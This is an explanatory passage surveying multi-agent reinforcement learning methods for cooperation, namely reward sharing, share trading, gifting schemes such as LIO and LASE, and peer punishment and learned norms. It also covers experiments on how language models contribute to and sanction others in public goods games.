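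With D3C, the four drivers' commutes returned to nearly 65 minutes, and commutes were also shorter on average across 1,000 randomly generated networks. In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the price of anarchy fell to 1. Gemp and colleagues also tested Coins, a game in which a player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 and the other player loses 2. The agents came close to the best achievable total but sometimes went back to taking each other's coins before recovering.

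In five-player Cleanup, D3C agents earned more than selfish ones, both individually and as a group. Agents trained only to maximise the group's total reward always ended up with three eating and two cleaning without eating, whereas D3C agents took turns. Willis and colleagues object that D3C may not reach the best outcome because it weighs the group's loss against the amount of sharing.

A selfish agent would also probably not choose to follow the D3C rule. The agent judges a division by the mixture of losses it currently bears, not by its original losses. When Gemp and colleagues used the original losses instead, the method worked for two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma but failed for three, five and ten. An agent can also pass its losses on without anyone's permission. Gemp and colleagues call this stealing, and note that a real market would need a stage at which the other side could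 refuse.

### Trading shares

In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) built a market with that stage. They used the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as above, so the players' combined reward per round is −4 if both defect and −2 if both cooperate.

| Arrangement | Combined reward |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Compulsory equal split | −2 |
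| Each agent chooses every round whether to share | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50 per cent | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10 per cent | −2 |

When agents chose whether to share every round, they did so at the same time as they chose their move, and sharing took effect only if both opted in. An agent whose partner is ready to share and cooperate gets −1 by doing the same and 0 by refusing and defecting. In the two trading versions, both agents must agree to a swap and to its reversal, so an agent can't take back its shares just before it defects. Prior commitment seems to explain the difference, as in the comparison between contracts and gifting.

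Trading was slow to work. With 50 per cent blocks, the agents first fell into mutual defection and only later escaped it by trading. With 10 per cent blocks, they ended up keeping about 40 per cent of their own rewards, although 60 per cent would have been low enough.

In a small two-agent version of Cleanup, Kölle and colleagues had each agent name the share of reward it wanted to keep. They applied the higher figure to both, so either agent could block sharing by naming 100 per cent. The agent that started near the river learned to clean it, and the other learned to pick apples. But their joint reward reached only about 11, and it was unclear whether that level would last.

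All these trades were one for one, which suits identical players. But a share in a good picker's income is worth more than a share in a poor one's. Kölle and colleagues regard setting fair prices as the hardest part of the scheme and suggest using a broker to do it.

### Who would sign

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain by signing, just as they do with the 1.5 fine. In Chicken, whether a player gains depends on what they expect the other to do. In Willis and colleagues' version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4. A player who is confident that the other will cooperate anyway can defect and get 4, so they have no reason to sign.

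In a larger group, a player may hope that the others will sign without it. In the four-player case from the table above, the scaled payoffs are −1 each if all cooperate and −2 each if none does. If three players share enough reward to make them cooperate, and the fourth stays out and defects, the three get about −1.67 each and the fourth gets 0. The three still do better than with no agreement, so they have reason to sign, but each player would prefer to be the one who stays out. The group can deal with this by making the agreement void unless all sign, as in the contracting game.

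Gemp and colleagues proved that in their many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using D3C do better than selfish agents in the same group. But players in that game decide separately how to treat each of the others, so the D3C agents can cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. Agents that clean a river to make apples grow can't exclude others in this way, because agents outside the agreement can pick the apples too.

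### What happens to effort

The simulated agents share their whole reward, net of any costs in the game. People and firms can usually share only revenue, and each bears the burden of its own effort. If an hour's work brings in 100 and the effort is equivalent to losing 40, the work is worth doing overall, but a worker who keeps only 29 per cent of the revenue would be 11 worse off for doing it.

Economists call this moral hazard in teams. In the standard setting, set out formally in Border's *Moral hazard in teams*, members' pay can depend only on the team's total output and must add up to it. Members will work as hard as is efficient only if each receives the full value of an extra unit of output, but their shares of that unit can't add up to more than one. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) concludes that a team needs an outside principal who can run a scheme in which pay doesn't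 have to equal output, for instance by keeping the output when it falls short of a target.

When people overuse a resource, weaker effort can help. Willis and colleagues propose that fishing nations exchange part of their profits, which would give each less reason to overfish. In *Output sharing in partnerships as a common pool resource management instrument*, Schott, Buckley and colleagues (2007) showed that in partnerships of the right size, the urge to free-ride exactly cancels the urge to overharvest. Schott, Buckley and colleagues tested this in *Output Sharing Among Groups Exploiting Common Pool Resources* with groups of twelve people who drew on a common pool, either alone or in partnerships of four or six that shared output equally. Behaviour came very close to the Nash prediction, and they found that sharing among the optimal number of partners produced the best possible outcome.

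Letting partners talk to each other upset this balance in a later experiment by Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues. The partners free-rode less and competed harder with other partnerships, which removed much of the gain. Cleanup has no such balance, since the group suffers from too little cleaning, and anything an agent loses by cleaning makes the problem worse.

### What must be observable

Counting the apples each agent eats is enough to enforce a sharing agreement in Cleanup, so no one has to watch the river. But the parties must know what everyone earned. D3C agents broadcast their rewards to the whole group at every step, but Mohamed and colleagues argue that such signals are rare outside simulations. In Harvest, where their agents' estimates of one another's rewards were weakest, agents with access to the true rewards produced more in total, though one agent received nearly all of the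 extra.

An estimate of others' rewards may be good enough for an agent that cares how they are doing, but two firms that have agreed to swap shares of their income need figures that both accept. Each firm also has a reason to understate its income, because a firm that keeps 29 per cent of what it declares gains 71 cents on every dollar it hides.

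## Gifts and learned rewards between peers

Contracts and sharing agreements need every agent's consent before play starts, and someone must then observe what the agents did or earned and enforce the agreed transfers. Gifts need none of this, because one agent hands reward to another during play and the transfer is complete at once. This would suit agents that have different owners and no shared authority to enforce agreements.

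In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would gain if A gave B 1.5 for cooperating. But in a single game, A has no reason to pay once B has cooperated, and if A pays in advance, B does better to take the gift and defect. A selfish agent will give only if the gift affects what the other does later. A gift may do this if the other agent is learning, because learning agents tend to repeat actions that are followed by reward, even if no one promised it.

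### Gifting as an extra action

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) tried the simplest version. They put ten agents in Harvest and gave each a "gifting beam", an extra action that splits 1 unit of reward equally among the other agents within range. The agents could also tag one another with a second beam, which removes the target from the game for 25 steps. The paper tests three variants of gifting, which differ in where the gifted reward comes from.

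| Variant | Cost of a gift to the giver | Limit on gifts | Did the group go through a collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 | None | No, only a brief dip |
| Fixed budget | 0 | 40 per episode | Yes |
| Replenishable budget | 0 | 1 for every 2 apples picked | Yes |

Agents cannot keep an unspent budget, so giving from it does not reduce their own reward, and the gifts add reward from outside the game. Only zero-sum gifts are budget-balanced.

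Agents without gifts stripped the orchard from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 of training. They recovered by learning to tag one another so often that few were left picking at any time. Both kinds of budgeted agents did the same. The zero-sum agents reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

Generosity explains little of this. Agents act partly at random during training, so they sometimes give by accident. An accidental zero-sum gift lowers the giver's reward only if another agent is in range, and Lupu and Precup think this taught agents to tag whoever stood in front of them. These agents could already tag accurately by the time apples ran short. They fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts for most of the period in which the other groups collapsed.

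Lupu and Precup also switched off both beams in trained agents. All of them eventually overpicked, but the zero-sum agents took longer to do so, which suggests that gifts had encouraged some restraint. Even so, agents in every variant eventually stopped giving. They could not tell one another apart, so they could not return a favour or withhold gifts from those who never gave.

### Basins of attraction

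*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves that in games played once, nobody gives in any equilibrium where no player randomises. Whatever the others do, dropping a zero-sum gift of size g while keeping the same action raises a player's payoff by exactly g. The game therefore keeps its original equilibria, so gifting cannot make cooperation an equilibrium in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only one.

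Gifting can help in a game with a good and a bad equilibrium, because it can affect which one the learners reach. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Wang and colleagues studied the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt or forage. Foraging always gives a payoff of 1. Hunting gives 2 if both players hunt, but a player that hunts alone gets a negative payoff r. The game has two equilibria, one in which both players hunt and one in which both forage.

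If the other player hunts with probability p, the average reward for hunting is 2p + r(1 − p). This exceeds 1 only if p is above (1 − r)/(2 − r). The worse it is to hunt alone, the more confident a player has to be that the other will hunt. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of agents 1,024 times from random starting points, with and without the option of giving the other agent 10.

| Payoff for hunting alone | Required probability that the other hunts | Runs ending with both hunting, no gifts | Runs ending with both hunting, gifts allowed |
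|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting was risky and hurt slightly when it was not, perhaps because extra actions make exploration harder. Even with gifts, about four runs in five ended with both players foraging. The gift was five times what a successful hunter earns, and riskier games needed larger gifts. At the middle level of risk, gifts raised the success rate from 7.8 to 12.1 per cent in groups of three and from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent in groups of four.

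In Wang and colleagues' one-shot model, the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't make hunting more attractive relative to foraging. They nevertheless describe gifts as reducing the recipient's risk. In the learning paths they calculated, the effect must come from the giver's loss of reward. Agents learn to stop giving because of this loss, and under the learning rule in that calculation, the change most strengthens the gift-free action that an agent already prefers. An agent that leans towards hunting can then commit to it before lone hunts discourage it. The agents in the table learned by a different rule, so their improvement may have another cause.

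### Learning to Incentivize Others

An ordinary learning agent has difficulty discovering that giving is in its own interest. It judges an action by the reward that follows in the same episode, but a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. That often takes many episodes, and until then the gift looks like a pure loss to the giver.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by having the giver calculate how its gifts will change what the recipient learns. Its method, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), gives each agent an incentive function in addition to its policy. This function takes the agent's observation and the other agents' latest actions, and sets a reward for each other agent between zero and a fixed cap. Training repeats four steps, shown here for one giver and one recipient.

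1. The agents play an episode. The recipient's reward at each step is r + g(η), where r comes from the game, g is the gift, and η stands for the adjustable numbers in the giver's incentive function.
2. The recipient learns as usual. If θ stands for the numbers that define its policy and V for its expected total reward including gifts, its new policy is θ′ = θ + β · ∂V/∂θ. It moves a small step, of size β, in the direction that raises V.
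3. The agents play another episode with their new policies, and the giver records J, its own reward from the game.
4. The giver adjusts η in the direction (∂θ′/∂η) · (∂J/∂θ′) − α · ∂L/∂η.

The product in the last step follows from the chain rule. Its first factor is how much changing the gifts would have changed the recipient's new policy, and its second is how much changing that policy would affect the giver. L is the total amount given in the first episode, and α sets how heavily that total counts against the giver. With several recipients, the giver adds up one such product for each.

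In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let θ be the probability that B cooperates, and suppose A gives B a reward of c for cooperating and d for defecting. Cooperating lowers B's own payoff by 1, so B's update is θ′ = θ + β(c − d − 1). Each extra unit of c raises θ′ by β, and each unit increase in θ raises A's payoff by 2. If giving rewards doesn't reduce A's payoff, A therefore raises c in proportion to 2β and lowers d at the same rate. Once c exceeds d by more than 1, B starts to cooperate more often. B influences A in the same way, and Yang and colleagues prove that the two converge to mutual cooperation.

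### Results in three games

In experiments that repeated a game with the same payoffs over several rounds, two LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2 per round. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary agent that could not give rewards, the ordinary agent learned to cooperate but the LIO agent defected, and their joint reward was near −3.

Their Escape Room game requires some agents to do unrewarded work. An agent that leaves through the door gets a reward of 10, but the door opens only while enough others are pulling a lever, and an agent that goes to the lever loses 1. The highest possible total reward is 9 with two players and 8 with three players, two of whom must pull the lever. LIO agents came close to both totals. Selfish agents stayed where they were or went to the closed door. Agents that could give rewards as one of their ordinary actions sometimes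 solved the game, but their results varied widely across the 20 runs.

In a small two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as agents trained centrally to maximise joint reward. Yang and colleagues tested the picker's incentive function on scripted partners at several points in training. For a time, the function gave much larger rewards for cleaning waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training it rewarded misses too, probably because the picker's real partner no longer missed and the picker had stopped learning to distinguish the two.

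A conflicting result weakens the evidence from Cleanup. Gemp and colleagues ran ordinary selfish agents in the same small Cleanup with a different learning program, and those agents also did well. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the selfish agents learned to clean but then competed for the apples. The Escape Room gives clearer support, because the selfish agents failed outright there.

### Who pays for the gifts

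When a LIO agent gives a gift, the recipient learns from a reward that includes it, but the giver's policy learns from a reward that does not subtract it. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each give the other 3, the maximum allowed there, for cooperating. The game gives each of them −1, but each learns from a reward of 2. The gifts add six units to the total reward, so the transfers don't satisfy budget balance.

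Yang and colleagues argue that the cost of giving rewards should count only in training the incentive function, since the policy does not decide what to give. But in their experiments it counted for little there too. They set α, the weight on the cost, to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup. In the Escape Room α was 1, but the agents learned from the cost at a tenth of the rate they learned from the benefit.

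The Prisoner's Dilemma example shows why such low values of α are needed. Raising c by one unit reduces A's reward by θ on average, because A pays only when B cooperates. A therefore raises c only if 2β is greater than αθ. With a learning step of 0.01 and the full cost counted, A raises c only while B cooperates less than 2 per cent of the time. With α at 0.0001, A always raises it. The giver's update counts the whole cost of a gift but only the benefit from the recipient's next small learning step, even though the recipient may go on cooperating for thousands of episodes. Yang and colleagues report that too high an α drives gifts to zero before they have any measurable effect, and they leave accounting for longer-term benefits to future work.

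LIO agents learn to cooperate, and their score of −2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma excludes gifts. But they are more like managers handing out bonuses from a company account than buyers spending their own money. The agents might give much less if their owners had to fund every gift.

### What LIO assumes about recipients

The standard version of LIO needs the other agents' policies and learning rules to calculate how they will respond. Gemp and colleagues object that this makes the method hard to scale and to decentralise. Yang and colleagues built another version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour. This version solved the Escape Room more slowly and still required access to the others' observations and rewards.

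The giver also assumes that the recipient takes an ordinary learning step and doesn't look ahead. A recipient that modelled how its behaviour affects the gifts could withhold cooperation to get larger ones.

Finally, recipients cannot refuse a gift, and this can leave them worse off. Yang and colleagues tested an Escape Room in which one agent could only pull the lever and only the other could use the door. The lever-puller could get 0 by staying where it was, but after training it pulled the lever and averaged less than 0, even with gifts included. It had learned to pull the lever while the gifts were large enough to make this worthwhile, and by the time staying put became better, it was exploring too little to notice. An agent that foresaw this outcome could have refused a contract.

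### Gifts based on empathy

Some later methods make agents give out of what they have earned. LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy), which Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed, has each agent give away shares of its own reward, so the transfers sum to zero. The size of the share depends on how helpful the other agent has just been. The agent compares how well it can expect to do after what everyone did with how well it would have expected to do on average, given what the other agent might have done instead:

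wᵢⱼ = [Qᵢ(a) − Σ p(aⱼ′) · Qᵢ(a with aⱼ′ in place of aⱼ)] / M

Here wᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's reward that goes to agent j, and Qᵢ is the total reward i expects after the combination of actions a. The sum runs over every action aⱼ′ that j could have taken, weighted by the probability i assigned to it. M is the gap between the best and worst j could have done for i, multiplied by the number of other agents so that no agent gives away more than it has. If the result is negative, the gift is zero. Agents don't need to see one another's policies or rewards, because each predicts the others' actions by estimating what they can see and working out what it would do in their place.

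In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, if A thought B would cooperate with probability p, and B does cooperate, A gives B a share of 1 − p of its reward. A gives half its reward if it thought cooperation as likely as not, but only 7 per cent if it was 93 per cent sure. The small reward for expected cooperation may be why two LASE agents in Kong and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma levelled off at cooperating about 93 per cent of the time instead of always. B also benefits from a share only if A's reward is positive. That repeated game pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation, but with the payoffs used above, mutual cooperation gives A a loss, and A would pass part of it on to B.

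Kong and colleagues found that LASE agents earned more as a group than LIO agents in Coins, Cleanup and two other simulated dilemmas. In four-player Cleanup, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples, but gifts from the other three made their rewards more equal. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, the LASE group scored 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained to maximise the group's total.

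LASE agents also gave more to a scripted cleaner than to a scripted agent that only picked apples. When Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent among three selfish learners in Cleanup, its gifts led one of the three to clean. In the same position, an agent that valued the group's total reward raised that total by about as much, but it did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing, so LASE is safer for an agent in a mixed group.

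It's less clear that a selfish agent would adopt LASE's rule. A LIO agent gives when it calculates that the gift will change the recipient's behaviour in a way that benefits the giver, whereas a LASE agent gives to an agent that helped it, even if that agent would have helped anyway. The designer has built in this reciprocity, which again changes the agent's objective.

### Later ways of rewarding peers

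A fixed gift or cap suits only one scale of payoffs. If all the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma were ten times larger, the temptation to defect would be 10, and a gift of at most 3 could not offset it. In *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024), agents agree on the size of their reward tokens through a decentralised, vote-like process, which worked better than fixed tokens in several dilemmas.

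*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIVE, a method that doesn't use the token. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. They reply with the difference between their own recent average and that reward, and both sides adjust their rewards by the difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim, so the defector gets −3 and the cooperator 0, and cooperation becomes the dominant strategy whatever the scale of the rewards. When the researchers changed the size of rewards during training, DRIVE agents mostly kept cooperating, while LIO agents got worse in every game except four-player Coins.

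However, DRIVE needs honest reports. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no lasting advantage by staying silent, because it also loses the transfers it would have received. But a lone defector that stays out of the exchange keeps its reward of 0 instead of dropping to −3. A false reply can also penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. DRIVE therefore needs something close to a prior agreement, which gifts were supposed to make unnecessary.

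In other recent work, the giver loses what it gives. In *History Matters* (2026), two simple learners each start with a balance of 1 unit. When one can help the other at a small loss to itself, the learner that would be helped first decides whether to offer its unit in return. The pair learned to cooperate fully, but because the offer is conditional, the program running the game has to enforce it.

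In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), giving also reduces a selfish agent's own reward, but the paper adds reputations, which Lupu and Precup's anonymous agents lacked. Agents rate one another, and the ratings influence who receives help later. The benefit of a generous act may reach the giver only through the opinions of many third parties. The method calculates this effect using a learned model of the other agents, so it doesn't need direct access to their policies. It adds no artificial reward for generosity.

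Agents may be able to cooperate without a way to transfer reward. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes agents called Reciprocators, which use their ordinary actions to help agents that have helped them and harm agents that have harmed them. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much the other agent has helped or hurt it, minus what it has already returned, and gets an internal bonus for acting in kind. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners averaged a reward of −1.98 each. When a selfish learner faced a Reciprocator, the learner averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. A Reciprocator does not need to know how its opponent learns, but it must see the opponent's rewards, and its designers set the bonus's weight by hand.

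## Punishment between peers

The harm that a Reciprocator returns is a sanction, a penalty that one agent imposes on another for its conduct. An agent that rewards cooperation gives up some of its own payoff each time the others cooperate, while an agent that threatens to punish defection does so only when somebody defects, and then it would rather another agent did the punishing.

### Who pays for punishing

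In a public goods game often used in experiments with people, four players each get 20 tokens a round, and every token a player puts into the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player who contributes all 20 therefore loses 12 overall and gives each of the others 8. After seeing what everyone contributed, a player can spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player. Suppose A, B and C contribute everything and D contributes nothing.

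| | A | B and C, each | D | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes D | 24 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| A spends 5 tokens punishing D | 19 | 24 | 29 | 96 |
| D contributes too | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 |

If D expects the same punishment every time, it does better to contribute, which earns it 32 tokens, than to withhold and be punished, which leaves it with 29. A then gains 8 tokens a round, so it recovers the 5 it spent on punishing D within one round. But B and C gain the same 8 without spending anything. Each of the three would prefer that another punish D, and if they all wait, D goes on contributing nothing. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which players who contribute to the pool leave the punishing to others.

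The threat also fails if the players know when the game ends. In the last round, punishing D costs 5 tokens and brings no later benefit, so a selfish player won't do it. D knows this and contributes nothing. Punishing in the round before can't change what D does in the last round, so a selfish player won't punish then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, nobody punishes or contributes.

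Punishing D is still cheap compared with paying it to contribute, which would take gifts of more than 12 tokens every round. But a gift only moves tokens between agents, while A's punishment destroys 20. Since D's contribution adds only 12 to welfare per round, the group gains only if the punishment leads D to contribute for at least two rounds.

### What people do

People punish much more than selfish players would. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran public goods experiments with and without a punishment stage. Without punishment, people typically contribute about half of their tokens at first and then less and less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) draws on their work and a later study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter to report that people contribute an average of 3.0 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it.

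The later study also found that some people punished those who had contributed a lot. Herrmann and colleagues called this antisocial punishment and found that it varied between societies. One explanation is that free riders are taking revenge on the cooperators who punished them. Where antisocial punishment is common, punishment stops working as discipline, because players may also lose tokens for contributing. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses "metanorms" to mean a society's informal rules about how to punish, which also differ substantially between societies.

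### Learning what the group punishes

Learning agents start without any idea of what counts as an offence. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn this from a public record of who punished whom and in what situation. Each agent trains a classifier, a program that sorts observations into categories, to predict whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent gets a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it doesn't. The agents aren't told which behaviour is good. If they happen to punish one kind of behaviour slightly more than others early on, the classifiers learn the pattern and the bonus strengthens it.

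In one of the two test games, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one. Half the agents get a reward of 2 for eating a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Planting earns nothing, so the agents must both agree on a colour and share the work. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning the same kind.

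Each agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and agents that have only been eating turn grey. Agents punish with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and another hit soon afterwards deducts 10 units from its reward and removes it for 25 more steps.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary learners that had the same beam but no classifier or bonus, using 20 training runs in the berry game and 10 in Cleanup. The groups with classifiers earned more in both games, even after subtracting the penalties and leaving out the bonus. In the berry game, the leading colour came to cover more than half the field on average, compared with a third in an even mix. The paper plots the gains in reward as curves without giving an average, and the runs differ widely. The agents with classifiers fired the beam about as often as ordinary learners in the berry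 game and more often in Cleanup, so the gain must have come from choosing different targets.

In Cleanup, agents with the full public record of punishments did better than agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves, which in turn did better than ordinary learners. The classifiers also had to stop learning partway through training. When Vinitsky and colleagues let them continue, group reward rose early and then fell, possibly because once nobody commits an offence, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops recognising it. A frozen classifier avoids this, but it can't learn a new rule if circumstances change.

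Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. A field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. If the agents eat everything that grows and share it evenly, an all-blue field gives an average reward of 1 per berry, compared with 1.5 for an all-red or all-green one. The blue groups therefore do better than a group with no shared rule, but they earn a third less than they would with red or green. An agent that starts planting red on its own only gets punished.

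### A pointless rule as practice

A rule can do some good even when obeying it has no direct benefit. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), groups of eight agents gather berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps later, when it cuts the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then an agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one did the harm.

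Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules: one forbade no berries, one forbade the poisonous berry, and one forbade both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that ate a forbidden berry was marked by a change of colour that only the other agents could see. Any agent hit by the punishing beam lost 35 points. The agent that fired it gained 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it was not.

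Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of rules they did, because punishment followed much sooner than the poison's own effect, and the groups ended up with more reward even after accounting for the reward lost to punishment. Surprisingly, adding the pointless rule brought a further benefit that was large but temporary. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules and compared their rewards in ten stretches of training. Groups with the additional rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth stretches, by about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations, although the last difference was not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

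Köster and colleagues explain the pointless rule's effect as practice. An agent has to learn separately which berries to avoid, but chasing and hitting an offender is the same skill whatever the offence. With two forbidden berries, agents see more offences early on and become good at punishing them sooner, which gives others a clearer reason to avoid the poisonous berry. The researchers tested this by putting trained agents alone in a room with a single object. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

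Where only the poisonous berry was forbidden, populations that punished more at first spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With the pointless rule added, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance with only 15 populations.

Neither experiment solves the second-order free-rider problem, because the designers rewarded agents for punishing. In Köster and colleagues' game, hitting an offender earns almost as much as eating four berries, and that reward comes from outside the game. The game also poses no social dilemma, because berries are so abundant that agents don't compete for them. Vinitsky and colleagues' games are real dilemmas, but their agents get a built-in bonus for punishing with the group. Firing takes only time, and hitting a rival leaves more food for the agent that fired. The experiments show that agents can learn whom to punish once punishing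 is worthwhile for them, but not that selfish agents would give up reward to punish, as A does in the example above.

### Language models choosing whether to have sanctions

Language models can read the rules of a game, so researchers can test whether the models would choose to have sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions grew by 60 per cent, and the group's members shared them equally. In one group, members could then spend a token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. The other group had no sanctions. An agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

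The comparison with people comes from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which participants moved towards the group with sanctions even when they had at first preferred no sanctions. The models from o1-mini down are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
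|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | close to 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
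| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every other model. In its written explanations, o1-mini correctly argued that without sanctions, contributing nothing gave it the highest payoff. But o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, and at medium effort it always chose sanctions and never free-rode, so the table doesn't show that more reasoning always makes a model less cooperative. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs, while the others are averages over five.

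People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. GPT-4o nearly always chose the group with sanctions but punished almost nobody. Since none of its agents free-rode, it is impossible to tell whether the threat of punishment made them contribute or they would have contributed anyway.

Punishment could also greatly reduce agents' earnings. The o3-mini agents at high effort, which punished the most relative to their rewards, averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions alone would have brought them to about 47.5, so their punishments removed roughly 10 tokens per agent per round.

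### What later models do

The gap between reasoning models and others has since closed, at least in games played once. *CoopEval* found that all six recent models it tested defect throughout in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. This result is little evidence about costly fines, because none of the four remedies in *CoopEval* adds a separate stage in which players can pay to fine one another. When a game is repeated or players can see one another's records, they can punish a defector only by defecting in a later round.

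Later experiments with punishment have mostly used small models that anyone can download. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in the four-player game with 20 tokens. In the last column, a positive number means that players who contributed more received more punishment.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment allowed | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed |
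|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Allowing punishment slightly lowered contributions at every model size, whereas it raised them by about 12 tokens among people. One reason may be that the models contributed far more than people do without punishment, so there was less free-riding to deter. But agents at three of the six sizes clearly punished the wrong players. Revenge does not seem to explain this, because agents punished in one round were hardly more likely to punish in the next. Teo also replaced the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points", and found no consistent effect. However, who was punished changed a good deal with wording and model size, and Teo thinks this result needs repeating.

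*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a similar result for a wider range of small models. The option to punish reduced final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by about half the available tokens. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishing. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. Some models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, so their contributions could hardly have risen.

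Punishment can work on language models, though. In *Bias Cascade (2026)*, one model's contributions fell from 46 per cent of its tokens to nothing over five rounds without punishment. With punishment allowed, they rose from 49 to 56 per cent and stayed there. Nobody punished again after the start, so the threat cost nothing while the agents obeyed, as in the ideal case. Final contributions were higher with punishment in every repeated run, but the paper presents this model as an example of success, so it may not be typical. How the strongest current models would use a power to punish is still largely untested.

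### Punishment can support any rule

Learned punishment can keep a bad rule in place as easily as a good one, which is a serious objection to relying on it. In the four-player game, D contributes because it would otherwise lose 15 tokens. If the others instead took 15 tokens from anyone who contributed, a rule against contributing would be equally stable. Either rule holds as long as the fine exceeds the gain from disobeying. For this reason, agents in the experiments avoided a harmless berry and planted a colour that none of them preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many such norms, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to deploy the agents.

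One approach lets agents punish each other but gives them a shared way to decide what deserves punishment. Köster and colleagues use marks for this, which they compare to the rulings of the law speaker in medieval Iceland. This official could publicly declare an act unlawful, and ordinary citizens then enforced the law. Agents with a common list of offences are less likely to punish one another because they follow different rules, or to mistake a punishment for an attack.

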